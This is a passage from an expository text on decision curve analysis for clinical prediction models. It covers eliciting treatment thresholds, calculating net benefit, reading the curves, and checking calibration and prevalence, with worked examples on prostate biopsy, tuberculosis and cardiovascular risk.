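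A more convincing explanation is that the doctors in these surveys had difficulty combining small probabilities. They could say roughly how many patients die with and without treatment, but their overall judgements barely reflected the difference. They may also have misunderstood what a low threshold means. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a threshold of 12% does not imply that 88% of treated patients have no tuberculosis, because most patients have a probability well above or well below the threshold. A public health official who makes that mistake will reject a 12% threshold for fear of mass overtreatment.

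Regret can be a legitimate value. A patient who could not bear being harmed by an unnecessary operation has a reason to want stronger evidence before agreeing to surgery, even if that makes the average outcome slightly worse. Scarffe and colleagues note that researchers often blame regret for irrational decisions, while others find that anticipating it makes people think more carefully. A doctor's regret is a weaker reason than a patient's, because it may partly be fear of blame.

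Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest a way to tell a mistaken threshold from a considered one. Few people can multiply two long numbers in their heads, but they accept a calculator's answer. Likewise, someone who has made a mistake about a threshold should change it after seeing what it implies, while someone who holds a considered value should keep it and be able to say why. The test is imperfect, since people can be stubborn about mistakes or give in to an expert, but it is better than assuming that every departure from the formula is a bias.

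### Checks before using a threshold

The simplest check is to ask the question in two formats. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, surveyed 214 hospital doctors about drugs that prevent blood clots in patients admitted to hospital. They asked what probability of a clot the doctors considered high risk, and the median answer was 5%. They also asked how many patients the doctors would treat, at most, to prevent one clot, and the median was 50. The drugs prevent 46% of clots, so treating 50 patients to prevent one requires a risk of 1/(50 × 0.46), or 4.3%. (The paper gives 5.4%, which does not follow from its own formula.)

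The two medians agree reasonably well, but both may be misleading. The answer scale for the first question ran from 0% to 10%, and 5% is the midpoint. Answers to the second question ranged from 1 to 1,000, even after the researchers excluded answers of 2,000 and a million. A published cost-effectiveness model put the threshold at 1%, or 0.3% if cost did not matter. Asking twice can show that someone misunderstood a question, but it can't detect a misconception shared by the whole profession.

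Comparing elicited thresholds with what doctors do doesn't settle whether the thresholds are credible. Mittman and colleagues estimated that half of patients with a predicted risk of 1.25% received drugs to prevent clots, which would mean treating about 174 patients to prevent one clot. But 61% of all patients received the drugs, and only 26% had a risk of at least 1.25%. If doctors treated higher-risk patients more often, an overall rate of 61% would require treating nearly everyone above 1.25% and nearly half of those below it. Hospital quality measures that favour prevention may also have influenced the prescriptions.

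The analyst should then show respondents what would happen to 1,000 patients if their threshold were used. The table shows this using the results Mittman and colleagues report for their model. Eligible patients are those without a high risk of bleeding.

| Threshold | Source of the threshold | Eligible patients treated | Clots and major bleeds per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No one receives the drugs | 0% | 17.8 |
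| 5.4% | Doctors' answers, as the paper converts them | 2% | 17.3 |
| 1.0% | Cost-effectiveness model | 25% | 15.9 |
| 0.3% | The same model, ignoring cost | 100% | 15.1 |

A doctor who answered 50 would now see that she would be withholding the drugs from about 98% of eligible patients and preventing almost none of the clots. She might lower her threshold, or she might reply that avoiding one event isn't worth giving hundreds of people daily injections. Treating 100% of eligible patients instead of 25% means treating about 830 more people for each clot or bleed avoided. The last column counts a clot and a major bleed as equally bad. She may dispute that too, so it helps to show the two separately.

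Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of having tuberculosis. About 100 have it, and 55 of them will die if no one is treated. Treating all 1,000 would kill about one person and make 58 seriously ill. A doctor with a threshold of 52.5% would treat none. If he accepts these figures and thinks the treatment works, he has to explain why 55 deaths are preferable to the harm from treatment. He may say he had expected to test the patients again in a week, in which case the analyst asked about the wrong decision.

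The analyst should ask again some time later. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023), groups of postgraduate health students listed the harms of wrongly acting and wrongly not acting, discussed them, and distributed 100 points among them. The threshold was the share of points given to the harms of wrongly acting. One group gave a threshold of 60.7% for treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, and 51.8% when it repeated the weighing. Another group's threshold for changing HIV treatment moved from 45.6% to 41.5%.

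These repeats took place in the same session, so they show the effect of reflection more than stability over time. Asking again after several weeks would be a harder test. The analyst should compare each person's two answers as well as the group averages, because an average can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. It also helps to change the facts on one occasion, for example by doubling the rate of side effects, and check that the threshold rises.

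Jacobs and colleagues also compared question formats. Two classes of students gave a treatment threshold of about 50% for drug-resistant tuberculosis when they weighed the harms directly, but about 36% when they judged individual patients. The first threshold implies that a missed case is as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and the second that it is about 1.8 times as bad. The study does not establish which threshold is closer to what the students would do in a clinic, so an analyst should keep both.

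Finally, the analyst should record the reasons for each answer. The lists of harms that Jacobs and colleagues collected make this easy, but they also reveal a possible weakness in the method. In one HIV group, 4 of the 11 harms came from changing treatment unnecessarily, and the threshold was 24%. In the other, 7 of the 13 did, and the threshold was 46%. The second group may have been more worried about unnecessary changes, or it may have given them more points only because it had split them into more items. The number of items does not determine the result, however, because the group that discussed isolating people with suspected COVID-19 had a threshold of only 43% even though more of its listed harms came from unnecessary isolation.

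If the reasons for a threshold are recorded, a later analyst can tell when it is out of date. Suppose a doctor required a 20% chance of tuberculosis before treating. If he chose 20% because the drugs were expensive, the threshold should fall when a health service starts to provide them free. If he chose it because he was worried about missing pneumonia, the price of the drugs wouldn't affect the threshold, but a quick test for pneumonia would.

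## Choosing a range, calculating net benefit and reading the curve

Doctors whose answers pass all these checks may still have different thresholds, and testing a prediction model only at 10% would not show whether it suited a doctor whose threshold was 6% or 15%. Analysts therefore choose a range of reasonable thresholds, such as the 5% to 20% that the urologist defended for prostate biopsy. They compare the model across that range with the default strategies of intervening for everyone or for no one.

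A single threshold is enough if everyone accepts it. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, imagine a consensus that anyone with more than a 20% risk of a cardiovascular event in the next five years should take statins. Doctors would then need only the net benefit at 20%, not the whole curve.

The analyst should set the range before calculating anything, because someone who has already seen where the model does well can usually find a reason to call those thresholds reasonable. The range should also leave out thresholds that nobody would use. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* gives the example of an 80% threshold for a cancer biopsy, which no reasonable person would demand, but it allows the graph to start at zero if the lowest reasonable threshold is 5% or 10%.

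### The formula

Compared with treating no one, a strategy gains B for each true positive and loses H for each false positive. If N is the number of people assessed, the average gain per person is (TP × B − FP × H)/N. Dividing by B, and replacing H/B with the odds at the threshold, gives the net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × pt/(1 − pt)

Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to a wine merchant's profit. A merchant who buys wine for €1 million and sells it for $1.5 million has to convert the cost into dollars before subtracting it. At $1.25 to the euro, the profit is $250,000. The harm-benefit ratio works like the exchange rate, converting unnecessary biopsies into the same units as cancers found so that one can be subtracted from the other.

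Their procedure for drawing a decision curve has five steps:

1. Choose a threshold probability, and count a patient as positive if the predicted risk is at or above it.
2. Count the true positives and the false positives.
3. Put both counts into the formula, with the odds at the same threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other thresholds in the range.
5. Do the same for every other model or test, and for the default strategies.

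The threshold determines both which patients the model flags and the weight of a false positive. A urologist who used 5% for the first and 20% for the second would biopsy men at 5% risk while believing that a biopsy is not worth doing below 20%.

If a study reports only sensitivity and specificity, an analyst can calculate net benefit as sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × pt/(1 − pt).

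### The blood marker at different thresholds

In the invented study of 100 men, 25 have high-grade cancer. The marker flags 72 men, 22 with cancer and 50 without. For a urologist with a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1/9, so the net benefits are

Biopsy everyone: 25/100 − 75/100 × 1/9 = 16.7%

Biopsy if the marker is high: 22/100 − 50/100 × 1/9 = 16.4%

Biopsying no one produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is always zero. This urologist should biopsy all the men, although the margin is small. The table shows the same calculation at other thresholds in his range.

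| Threshold | Cost ratio | Biopsy everyone | Use the marker | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 21.1% | 19.4% | Biopsy everyone |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 16.7% | 16.4% | Biopsy everyone |
| 15% | 5.7 to 1 | 11.8% | 13.2% | Use the marker |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 6.3% | 9.5% | Use the marker |

The two lines cross where the net benefits are equal. Writing w for the odds at the threshold and working in percentage points,

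25 − 75w = 22 − 50w

3 = 25w

so w is 0.12 and pt is 0.12/1.12, or about 11%, the same threshold at which the three missed cancers balance the 25 avoided biopsies. A urologist with a lower threshold should ignore the marker and biopsy everyone. One whose threshold is higher, but still within the range, should use it.

The lines cross twice more above the range. Biopsying everyone becomes worse than biopsying no one when 75w exceeds 25, which happens at a threshold of 25%. Kerr and colleagues show that the lines for these two default strategies always cross at the prevalence, which is also 25% here. The marker's net benefit falls to zero when 50w equals 22, at a threshold of about 31%. Above that threshold, biopsying none of these men is the best of the three strategies.

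To read a decision curve, one finds a threshold on the horizontal axis and sees which line is highest there. A model can have a high net benefit at one threshold and none at another. Vickers and colleagues describe a comparison of the American Framingham model with QRISK, which researchers developed on British patients, for predicting cardiovascular disease in the UK. At one widely used cut-off, Framingham's net benefit was zero or negative, so using it there would have been no better than treating no one.

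### What a net benefit of 16% means

Net benefit is measured in true positives. A net benefit of 16.4% is equivalent to biopsying 164 men out of every 1,000 and finding cancer in all of them. The marker actually leads to 720 biopsies per 1,000 men, of which 220 find cancer and 500 are unnecessary. Nine unnecessary biopsies offset one detected cancer, so the 500 reduce the 220 by about 56, to 164.

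The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, and is reached by treating everyone who has the disease and nobody else. A net benefit of 5% is therefore excellent if 6% of patients have the disease and poor if 40% do. Kerr and colleagues prefer to divide net benefit by prevalence, which makes the maximum 100%. In one of their examples, 10% of people have the disease and a model has a net benefit of 0.055 at a threshold of 6%. The model achieves 55% of the maximum, compared with 43% for treating everyone.

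Where doctors already treat everyone, it may be more natural to count the interventions that a model would save. The conversion is

Unnecessary interventions avoided = (net benefit of model − net benefit of treating everyone) × (1 − pt)/pt

At a threshold of 20%, the marker's advantage over biopsying everyone is 3.25 percentage points. Multiplying this by 4 gives 13 unnecessary biopsies avoided per 100 men. Papers often describe such a figure as the reduction achieved without missing any cases, which is easy to misunderstand. The marker actually avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men and misses three cancers, and the 13 is what remains after subtracting four biopsies for each missed cancer.

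The baseline depends on current practice. Urologists routinely biopsy men with a high PSA, so a new test for these men has to improve on biopsying all of them. Urologists do not normally biopsy men with a low PSA, so a test for that group has to improve on not biopsying any of them.

### When the test does harm

In decision theory, any improvement in net benefit is worth having, however small, just as a merchant choosing between two trades takes the more profitable one. This assumes that using the model costs nothing, which is nearly true if the model needs only age and a PSA result but not if it needs an MRI scan.

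An analyst can subtract the scan's harm from the net benefit. The investigators would do at most 30 MRI scans to find one cancer, so the deduction is 1/30, or 0.033, at every threshold if every patient is scanned, and half that if only half of them are.

This can change which strategy is best. If the marker required such a scan instead of a blood sample, its net benefit at a threshold of 20% would fall from 9.5% to 6.17%, just below the 6.25% for biopsying everyone. The marker would be the best strategy only for thresholds between about 20.2% and 27.2%, which is entirely outside the urologist's range.

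Analysts can also omit the deduction and judge the difference informally. At a threshold of 20%, using the marker on 100 men gains the equivalent of 3.25 cancers found, or one for every 31 men tested. A urologist who would test at most 30 men to find one cancer should narrowly decide against the marker. For a blood test, he might accept testing several hundred men per cancer found.

### Expected cost, regret and the Brier score

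Computer scientists usually measure how much a classifier's mistakes cost, and two papers from 2025 show that this leads to the same choices as net benefit. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, start from regret. Here it means the average cost of a strategy's errors compared with perfect decisions, and has nothing to do with how bad a doctor feels. At a threshold t, a false positive costs t and a false negative costs 1 − t, so

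Regret = t × FP/N + (1 − t) × FN/N

The true positives are all the real cases except those missed, so TP/N equals the prevalence minus FN/N. Substituting this into the formula for net benefit gives

Net benefit = prevalence − regret/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, the marker's regret is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.077. Dividing this by 0.9 and subtracting the result from 0.25 gives a net benefit of 16.4% again. Biopsying everyone has a slightly lower regret, 0.075, and therefore a slightly higher net benefit.

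Millard and colleagues reach the same result for cost curves, which plot a classifier's expected cost against the relative cost of the two errors. In one version, the Brier curve, the cost is exactly twice the regret defined above. At any threshold, the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest cost on the Brier curve, so a hospital choosing a model for a single threshold can use either graph.

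The methods diverge when someone wants to summarise a whole curve in one number. The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predictions and what happened. Take a man with cancer whose predicted risk is 30%. His squared error is 0.7², or 0.49. Every threshold above 30% would miss him, and adding up the cost of missing him, 2(1 − t), over all thresholds from 30% to 100% also gives 0.49. (Flores and colleagues equate the score with the average regret. With their definition of regret it is twice the average, but this does not affect which model scores better.)

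The Brier score thus gives as much weight to thresholds between 80% and 95% as to those between 5% and 20%. For a biopsy model, most of the score reflects decisions that no urologist would make. Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages regret over only a chosen range. The analyst first moves every prediction outside the range to its nearer end. With a range of 5% to 20%, predictions of 60% and 90% both become 20%, since either would lead to a biopsy at every threshold in the range.

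They applied this to models of breast cancer risk, which doctors use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. They adjusted one model to perform well around 2%, and its Brier score was 0.0415, much worse than the unadjusted version's 0.0263. When the score covered only the recommended thresholds, the adjusted model did better, with 0.000545 against 0.000662. It would still be a poor choice for any decision that required a higher threshold.

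Net benefit counts a true positive as 1 at every threshold, so its average over the range can rise even when patients lose more than they gain. Suppose two patients both consider an unnecessary biopsy to be 1 unit of harm. The one with a threshold of 5% must value finding a cancer at 19 units, and the one with a threshold of 20% at only 4. If a new model loses half a percentage point of net benefit at 5% and gains a full point at 20%, the average rises. In units of harm, however, 100 patients like the first lose a total of 9.5, while 100 like the second gain only 4.

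The Brier curve instead assumes that the costs of the two errors always add up to the same total. Millard and colleagues consider neither assumption safe in general. Older men may benefit less from finding prostate cancer and have more complications from a biopsy, but the benefit and the risk need not change with age at the same rate. An analyst who wants a single number has to state how the benefits and harms vary among patients.

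Most machine-learning researchers assume a single threshold without stating it. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on this kind of classifier reported accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly. Ranking models by accuracy is the same as ranking them by net benefit at a threshold of 50%.

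### Choosing the threshold from the finished curve

Choosing the threshold at which a finished curve shows the model doing best is circular, because the threshold is an input to the calculation. Kerr and colleagues point out that drawing the curve requires only each patient's predicted risk and whether the patient had the disease. These data don't include the benefits and harms of treatment, so no one can infer them from the curve. Two hospitals that used the same model for the same patients, one to decide whom to telephone and the other to decide whom to operate on, would get the same curve but need very different thresholds.

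One form of the error is to pick the threshold with the highest net benefit. Net benefit normally falls as the threshold rises, so this leads to very low thresholds. The marker's net benefit is 19.4% at a threshold of 5% and 9.5% at 20%, even though it finds the same 22 cancers and causes the same 50 unnecessary biopsies at both. Net benefit is lower at 20% only because the higher threshold gives each unnecessary biopsy more weight.

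The other form is to pick the threshold where the model's net benefit is furthest above that of the default strategies. For the marker, that threshold is 25%, the prevalence, where its net benefit is 5.3 percentage points higher than that of either default. Its lead over the better default is 3.25 points at 20% and 0.6 at 30%. Below the prevalence, the better default is biopsying everyone, which causes more false positives than the marker and so loses net benefit faster as the threshold rises, widening the gap. Above the prevalence, the better default is biopsying no one, which stays at zero while the marker's net benefit keeps falling, so the gap narrows. A well-calibrated model follows the same pattern. Choosing the largest gap therefore amounts to setting the threshold at the prevalence, as maximising the Youden index does.

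*Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT* reports the "optimum" net benefit of its model at a threshold of about 0.5 and concludes that the model offers the greatest clinical advantage there. One would expect a peak there if about half the test cases were metastases, whatever the consequences of missing one. A threshold of 0.5 implies that missing a metastasis is no worse than a false alarm, which few oncologists are likely to accept.

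*First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* found that its model beat both default strategies only at thresholds from about 12.5% to 14.5%. It places the model's main clinical value in that range, near the prevalence of 14.4%. But any advantage a weak model has will tend to be near the prevalence, where the default strategies are easiest to beat. The result matters only if diabetes and its treatment give doctors reason to act at a risk of 13% or 14%. The paper acknowledges that such a narrow range limits any usefulness.

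### Ranges in published studies

Capogrosso and Vickers checked 50 articles for six errors they had noticed in an earlier, informal reading. The choice of range was a common problem.

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Did not choose an appropriate range of thresholds | 54% |
| Did not smooth the curves | 50% |
| Did not clearly report whether they had corrected the curve for overfitting | 61% of the studies that corrected their model for it |
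| Used the correct outcome | 92% |
| Interpreted the curve correctly | 92% |

Overfitting makes a model look better on the patients used to build it than on new ones. Smoothing removes small jumps in the curve that arise by chance, such as when no patient in the sample has a predicted risk between 11% and 12%. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* recommends calculating net benefit only every 2.5 percentage points and then smoothing the line, but notes that some statisticians prefer to show the data unsmoothed. Failing to smooth is therefore a less serious fault than choosing the wrong range.

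Capogrosso and Vickers conclude from the 92% that the method is clear and intuitive. That seems generous, and Vickers co-invented the method. An author can correctly report which line is highest between 0% and 90% and still leave a doctor unsure whether to use the model, because most of that range is irrelevant to the decision.

Papers published in 2026 still plot very wide ranges. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* calculates net benefit for thresholds from 0 to 95%, and reports the consequences in detail at five thresholds between 5% and 30%. The model adds net benefit at thresholds from about 10% to 30%. But the paper argues that sending a patient straight to an invasive procedure requires a threshold above about 50%, because an unnecessary procedure is worse than an extra scan. Only 8 of the 8,823 patients in the first group had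 a predicted probability above 50%, so using the model at those thresholds is almost the same as referring no one.

The paper acknowledges this and does not recommend the model for that decision. It suggests that the lower thresholds might suit a different decision, such as whose case to review first. If the range had been fixed in advance at 50% and above, the negative result would have been the main finding.

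*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* also plots thresholds up to 95%, but specifies beforehand that it will interpret only those from 5% to 30%. It gives the cost ratios at both ends of that range, 19 to 1 and about 2.3 to 1, and includes the other thresholds to illustrate how much net benefit depends on the threshold. Plotting them does little harm as long as readers notice the restriction. But the 5% to 30% range covers two actions, sending a sample to an expert and taking more tissue from the patient. Each should have its own range, because a second look at a slide does the patient far less harm than another procedure.

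Researchers can also disagree about the range for the same kind of decision. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% for prostate biopsy, whereas *Stratified Analysis of Patients Within the PSA Gray Zone (4–10 ng/mL)* treats 20%, 30% and 40% as clinically relevant, although the 30% comes from the Youden index. A 40% threshold implies that a missed cancer is only one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The paper's model beat both default strategies at all thresholds from about 1% to 48% in the patients used to build it, so the choice of range did not affect the conclusion. In a separate group of 63 patients, the model showed limited net benefit, which the paper attributes to the small sample.

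### When a range is enough

Vickers and colleagues invent a prediction model as well as the blood marker. The model is slightly worse than biopsying everyone at very low thresholds, because its probabilities are a little inaccurate, but it has the highest net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 20%. Every urologist whose threshold is in that range should use it, so there is no need to find each urologist's exact threshold.

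The line for the marker itself crosses the line for biopsying everyone at a threshold of about 11%, in the middle of the range, so the best strategy depends on the urologist's threshold. When lines cross like this, Vickers and colleagues advise in their 2019 guide concluding that the benefit is unproven, or that the test is useful only for people with certain preferences. They also suggest a fuller decision analysis, which might involve eliciting preferences from a sample of patients. An analyst who starts with a range can therefore wait to elicit preferences until it is clear whether the lines cross within it.

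Even then, a rough answer may be good enough. Suppose a urologist says 10% when his considered threshold is 12%. He will biopsy everyone when he should have used the marker, which lowers net benefit by 0.4 percentage points, equivalent to finding about four fewer cancers per 1,000 men. If he says 5% and his considered threshold is 20%, the same mistake is equivalent to finding more than 32 fewer. Errors in elicitation matter little near a crossing, where the strategies have almost equal net benefit, and cause a large loss only when they put someone far on the wrong side of it.

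Some elicitation errors are that large. The respondents in Rwanda gave a median threshold of 52.5% for treating tuberculosis, but their own estimates of the risks implied 2.8%. A range that included both figures would cover half the scale, and few models are the best strategy across so much of it. But a range that is too narrow may miss a crossing that matters to some patients.

A strategy can also have the highest net benefit throughout the range and still be wrong for some people whose thresholds fall within it. The net benefit at 20%, for example, is calculated from the whole population, although only some patients have a threshold of 20%. Kerr and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented population of two groups, one with a threshold of 40% and the other 60%.

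| | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit at 40%, whole population | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Net benefit at 40%, group with that threshold | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Net benefit at 60%, whole population | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| Net benefit at 60%, group with that threshold | 0.140 | 0.191 |

Model I is slightly better on the population curves at both thresholds, so an analyst relying on them would recommend it to everyone, even though Model II is much better for the second group. A model's population curve is accurate for both groups only if they have the same prevalence, the same distribution of predictions among people with the disease, and the same distribution of predictions among people without it.

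Prostate biopsy may not meet that condition. The urologist expected older men to have higher thresholds, and older men are also more likely to have cancer. Kerr and colleagues recommend a separate curve for each group with its own threshold. To draw those curves, an analyst has to know at least roughly which patients have which thresholds, and a range for the whole population does not show this.

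## Checking the probabilities behind the curve

A urologist who has chosen a 10% threshold still needs a model that estimates each man's risk correctly. If the model doubles every risk, a man with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of 5%. By acting at that point, the urologist treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, although he believes it is 9 times as bad. If the model halves every risk, he acts at a true risk of 20% and treats a missed case as only 4 times as bad. Asking him about his threshold again would not reveal the error, because the error is in the model.

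Suppose 1,000 men fall into three groups.

| Men | True risk | Cancers | Risk according to the doubling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | 8 | 4% |
| 300 | 7% | 21 | 14% |
| 300 | 30% | 90 | 60% |

With correct probabilities, the urologist biopsies only the last group. He finds 90 cancers and does 210 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of 6.7%. With the doubling model he also biopsies the middle group, which adds 21 cancers and 279 unnecessary biopsies. Nine unnecessary biopsies offset one cancer found, so the additional 279 offset 31 cancers. Net benefit falls to 5.7%, equivalent to finding ten fewer cancers.

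The area under the curve (AUC), the most widely reported measure of a prediction model, cannot detect this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it, so it depends only on how the model ranks people. Vickers and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide that dividing every prediction by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk was 4%. No one in the table would then have a predicted risk above 3%, and the urologist would biopsy nobody.

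Detecting the error requires data on who turned out to have the disease. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, describe a way to calculate net benefit without such data, by counting a man with a predicted risk of 60% as 0.6 of a true positive and 0.4 of a false positive. They allow this only for a well-calibrated model. For the doubling model, this method would give a net benefit of 18%, more than three times the true figure.

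### Event rates on either side of the threshold

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows that two simple proportions determine whether a model beats the default strategies. At a given threshold, let s be the share of patients the model flags, f the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and u the share of unflagged patients who have it. The true positives are then s × f of all patients and the false positives s × (1 − f). Putting these into the formula for net benefit and simplifying gives

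Net benefit = s × (f − pt)/(1 − pt)

This is above zero, the net benefit of intervening for no one, exactly when f exceeds the threshold. Similar algebra gives the model's lead over intervening for everyone:

Lead over intervening for everyone = (1 − s) × (pt − u)/(1 − pt)

The lead is positive exactly when u is below the threshold. Disease must be common enough among the people a doctor treats to justify treating them, and rare enough among the rest to justify leaving them untreated.

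We can check the formulas against the blood marker example. The marker flags 72 men, 22 of whom have cancer, so f is 30.6%. Three of the 28 unflagged men have cancer, so u is 10.7%. The marker should therefore beat both defaults at thresholds between 10.7% and 30.6%, the points where its line crossed theirs. At a threshold of 20%, the first formula gives 0.72 × 0.106/0.8, or 9.5%, and the second gives 0.28 × 0.093/0.8, or 3.25%. Both match the earlier results.

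Hoessly suggests plotting f against the threshold next to the decision curve. This helps at high thresholds, where the net benefits of competing models all shrink towards zero and become hard to tell apart.

A model can meet both conditions and still be badly calibrated. At a threshold of 10%, the doubling model flags 600 men. Of these, 18.5% have cancer, compared with only 2% of the men it doesn't flag, so the model comfortably beats both defaults. Yet it leads the urologist to biopsy 300 men whose risk of cancer is 7%. The conditions concern averages over everyone above or below the threshold, whereas the cost ratio concerns patients close to it. An analyst should therefore also check the event rate in a narrow band around the threshold, such as among men with predicted risks between 8% and 12%.

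Good calibration in a whole population can also hide harm to groups within it. Hoessly imagines 50 men and 50 women, a threshold of 50%, and a model that gives everyone a risk of either 80% or 20%. Both figures are right on average, but the ten men with a predicted risk of 80% have a true risk of 40%, and the ten women with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 60%. Using the model is better overall than treating everyone or treating no one, but treating all the women and none of the men would be better still.

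### Too high for statins, too low for biopsies

Framingham performed worse than QRISK in the UK because its predicted risks were too high. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a test by Collins and Altman that compared QRISK2 with a version of Framingham modified by NICE, the body that writes treatment guidelines for England, on two million UK patients. Framingham's AUC was slightly higher, at 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional 20% threshold for preventive treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham 206.

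*Calibration of risk prediction models* (Van Calster and Vickers, 2015) reports that the NICE version of Framingham did worse than treating no one at thresholds of around 20% and above. Hoessly's first condition implies that the share of flagged people who developed cardiovascular disease within ten years must have been lower than the threshold. At a threshold of 25%, for example, fewer than a quarter of them must have developed it. A doctor who followed the model would have overtreated patients while believing that each had at least a 20% risk.

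*Prospective multi-institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators* (Nam and colleagues, 2011) tested two calculators on 2,130 men, 40.7% of whom had cancer. The Sunnybrook calculator underestimated risk. Over a range of thresholds below 40.7%, it did worse than biopsying all the men, who were already at elevated risk, because too many of those it would have spared a biopsy had cancer. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial calculator overestimated risk at higher thresholds and did worse than biopsying no one at some of them.

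Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in simulations that distorted correct risks for 500,000 patients. Overestimation could make a model worse than treating no one at thresholds above the event rate, and underestimation could make it worse than treating everyone at thresholds below that rate. Any distortion lowered net benefit, but the loss was smaller at thresholds near the event rate and for models that ranked patients well. Predictions that were too close to the average never made a model worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

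Whether overestimation or underestimation is more dangerous therefore depends on the decision. A 20% threshold for statins is well above the 8.7% of men who developed cardiovascular disease in Collins and Altman's data, so overestimation is the main worry. The urologist's range of 5% to 20% is well below the share of men with cancer in Nam's study, so underestimation is the greater worry for him.

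In a more recent comparison, *External Validation of the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group Risk Calculator*, the model that ranked patients better was also the worse calibrated. In a Swedish screening cohort, the Rotterdam calculator had an AUC of 0.74 and the other calculator had 0.70. The Rotterdam calculator's median predicted risk of significant cancer was 3.3%, but 18% of the men had it. On average, its predicted odds would have had to be about three times as high to match the results. Tripling the odds turns a predicted 10% into a true 25%, so the urologist's ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1.

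A model that is well calibrated when first tested may not stay that way. QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, overestimated risk among the highest-risk patients in England, according to *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, which introduced a replacement called QR4. Calibration also depends on what counts as an event. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* found that SCORE2, a European model, slightly overestimated men's risk under two definitions of cardiovascular disease and underestimated it under a third. A threshold that a doctor chose for heart attacks and strokes does not fit a model that also predicts milder events.

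### When the prevalence changes

A model built in a specialist hospital, where many patients have the disease, will often overestimate risk in a local clinic. A simple correction exists if patients with the disease look alike in both places, and so do patients without it. A given set of test results then multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor everywhere, and only the starting odds differ. The correction is

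Corrected odds = predicted odds × new prevalence odds/old prevalence odds

where the prevalence odds are the prevalence divided by one minus the prevalence.

The same correction applies to case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with and without the disease separately and so set the prevalence themselves. Suppose they recruit 500 of each, but only 10% of the patients a doctor sees have the disease. The old odds are 1 and the new odds are 1/9, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes 10%, and a predicted risk of 10% becomes 1.2%. A doctor who applied a 10% threshold to the uncorrected predictions would be treating a missed case as 81 times as bad as a false positive.

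The analyst has to correct the net benefit as well. Rousson and Zumbrunn recommend taking sensitivity and specificity from the case-control study and the true prevalence from another source. This correction can reverse a conclusion. In the blood marker study, 25% of the men had cancer, and at a threshold of 10%, biopsying everyone was slightly better than using the marker. If researchers had chosen the men so that 25% had cancer, and the true prevalence was 10%, biopsying everyone would have a net benefit of zero and using the marker would have a net benefit of 2.1%.

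Rousson and Zumbrunn suggest drawing decision curves for several plausible prevalences when the true prevalence is unknown. Their example is a heart study in which 30% of participants died of coronary disease within 30 years. They redrew the curves for prevalences of 15% and 45%, and the thresholds at which the models outperformed the defaults changed with the assumed prevalence.

Van Calster and Vickers give an example of a large shift. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation does no good if the tissue is benign. A model built on 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue, predicts which patients could avoid surgery. Among 315 patients in Indiana, only 27% had benign tissue. Multiplying the predicted odds by the correction factor, (0.27/0.73)/(0.52/0.48) or 0.34, lowers a predicted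 80% chance of benign tissue to 58%.

A surgeon who considers leaving a tumour behind four times as bad as operating needlessly should omit surgery only when the chance of benign tissue is at least 80%. If he relied on the uncorrected model in Indiana, he would omit it when the actual chance was about 58%, as if leaving a tumour were only 1.4 times as bad. On the decision curve, the model did worse than operating on everyone at thresholds between 65% and 90%.

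The prevalence correction would not have fixed this model completely, because its predictions were also too extreme. Van Calster and Vickers instead adjusted the predictions to the event rates observed in Indiana, and the model then no longer did worse than either default. They tested the adjustment on the same patients they had used to make it, so it may work less well on others.

The correction can make predictions less accurate. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing blocked heart arteries in patients with chest pain. Researchers built it on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease, and others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Because prevalence was higher in Innsbruck, the correction would multiply the predicted odds by 1.75. But the model already overestimated risk there, so the correction would increase the error. Patients with the same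 disease status must have differed between the two places. Analysts should use the correction only when they have no local outcomes to compare with the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without for a precise comparison.

### Overfitting and cross-validation

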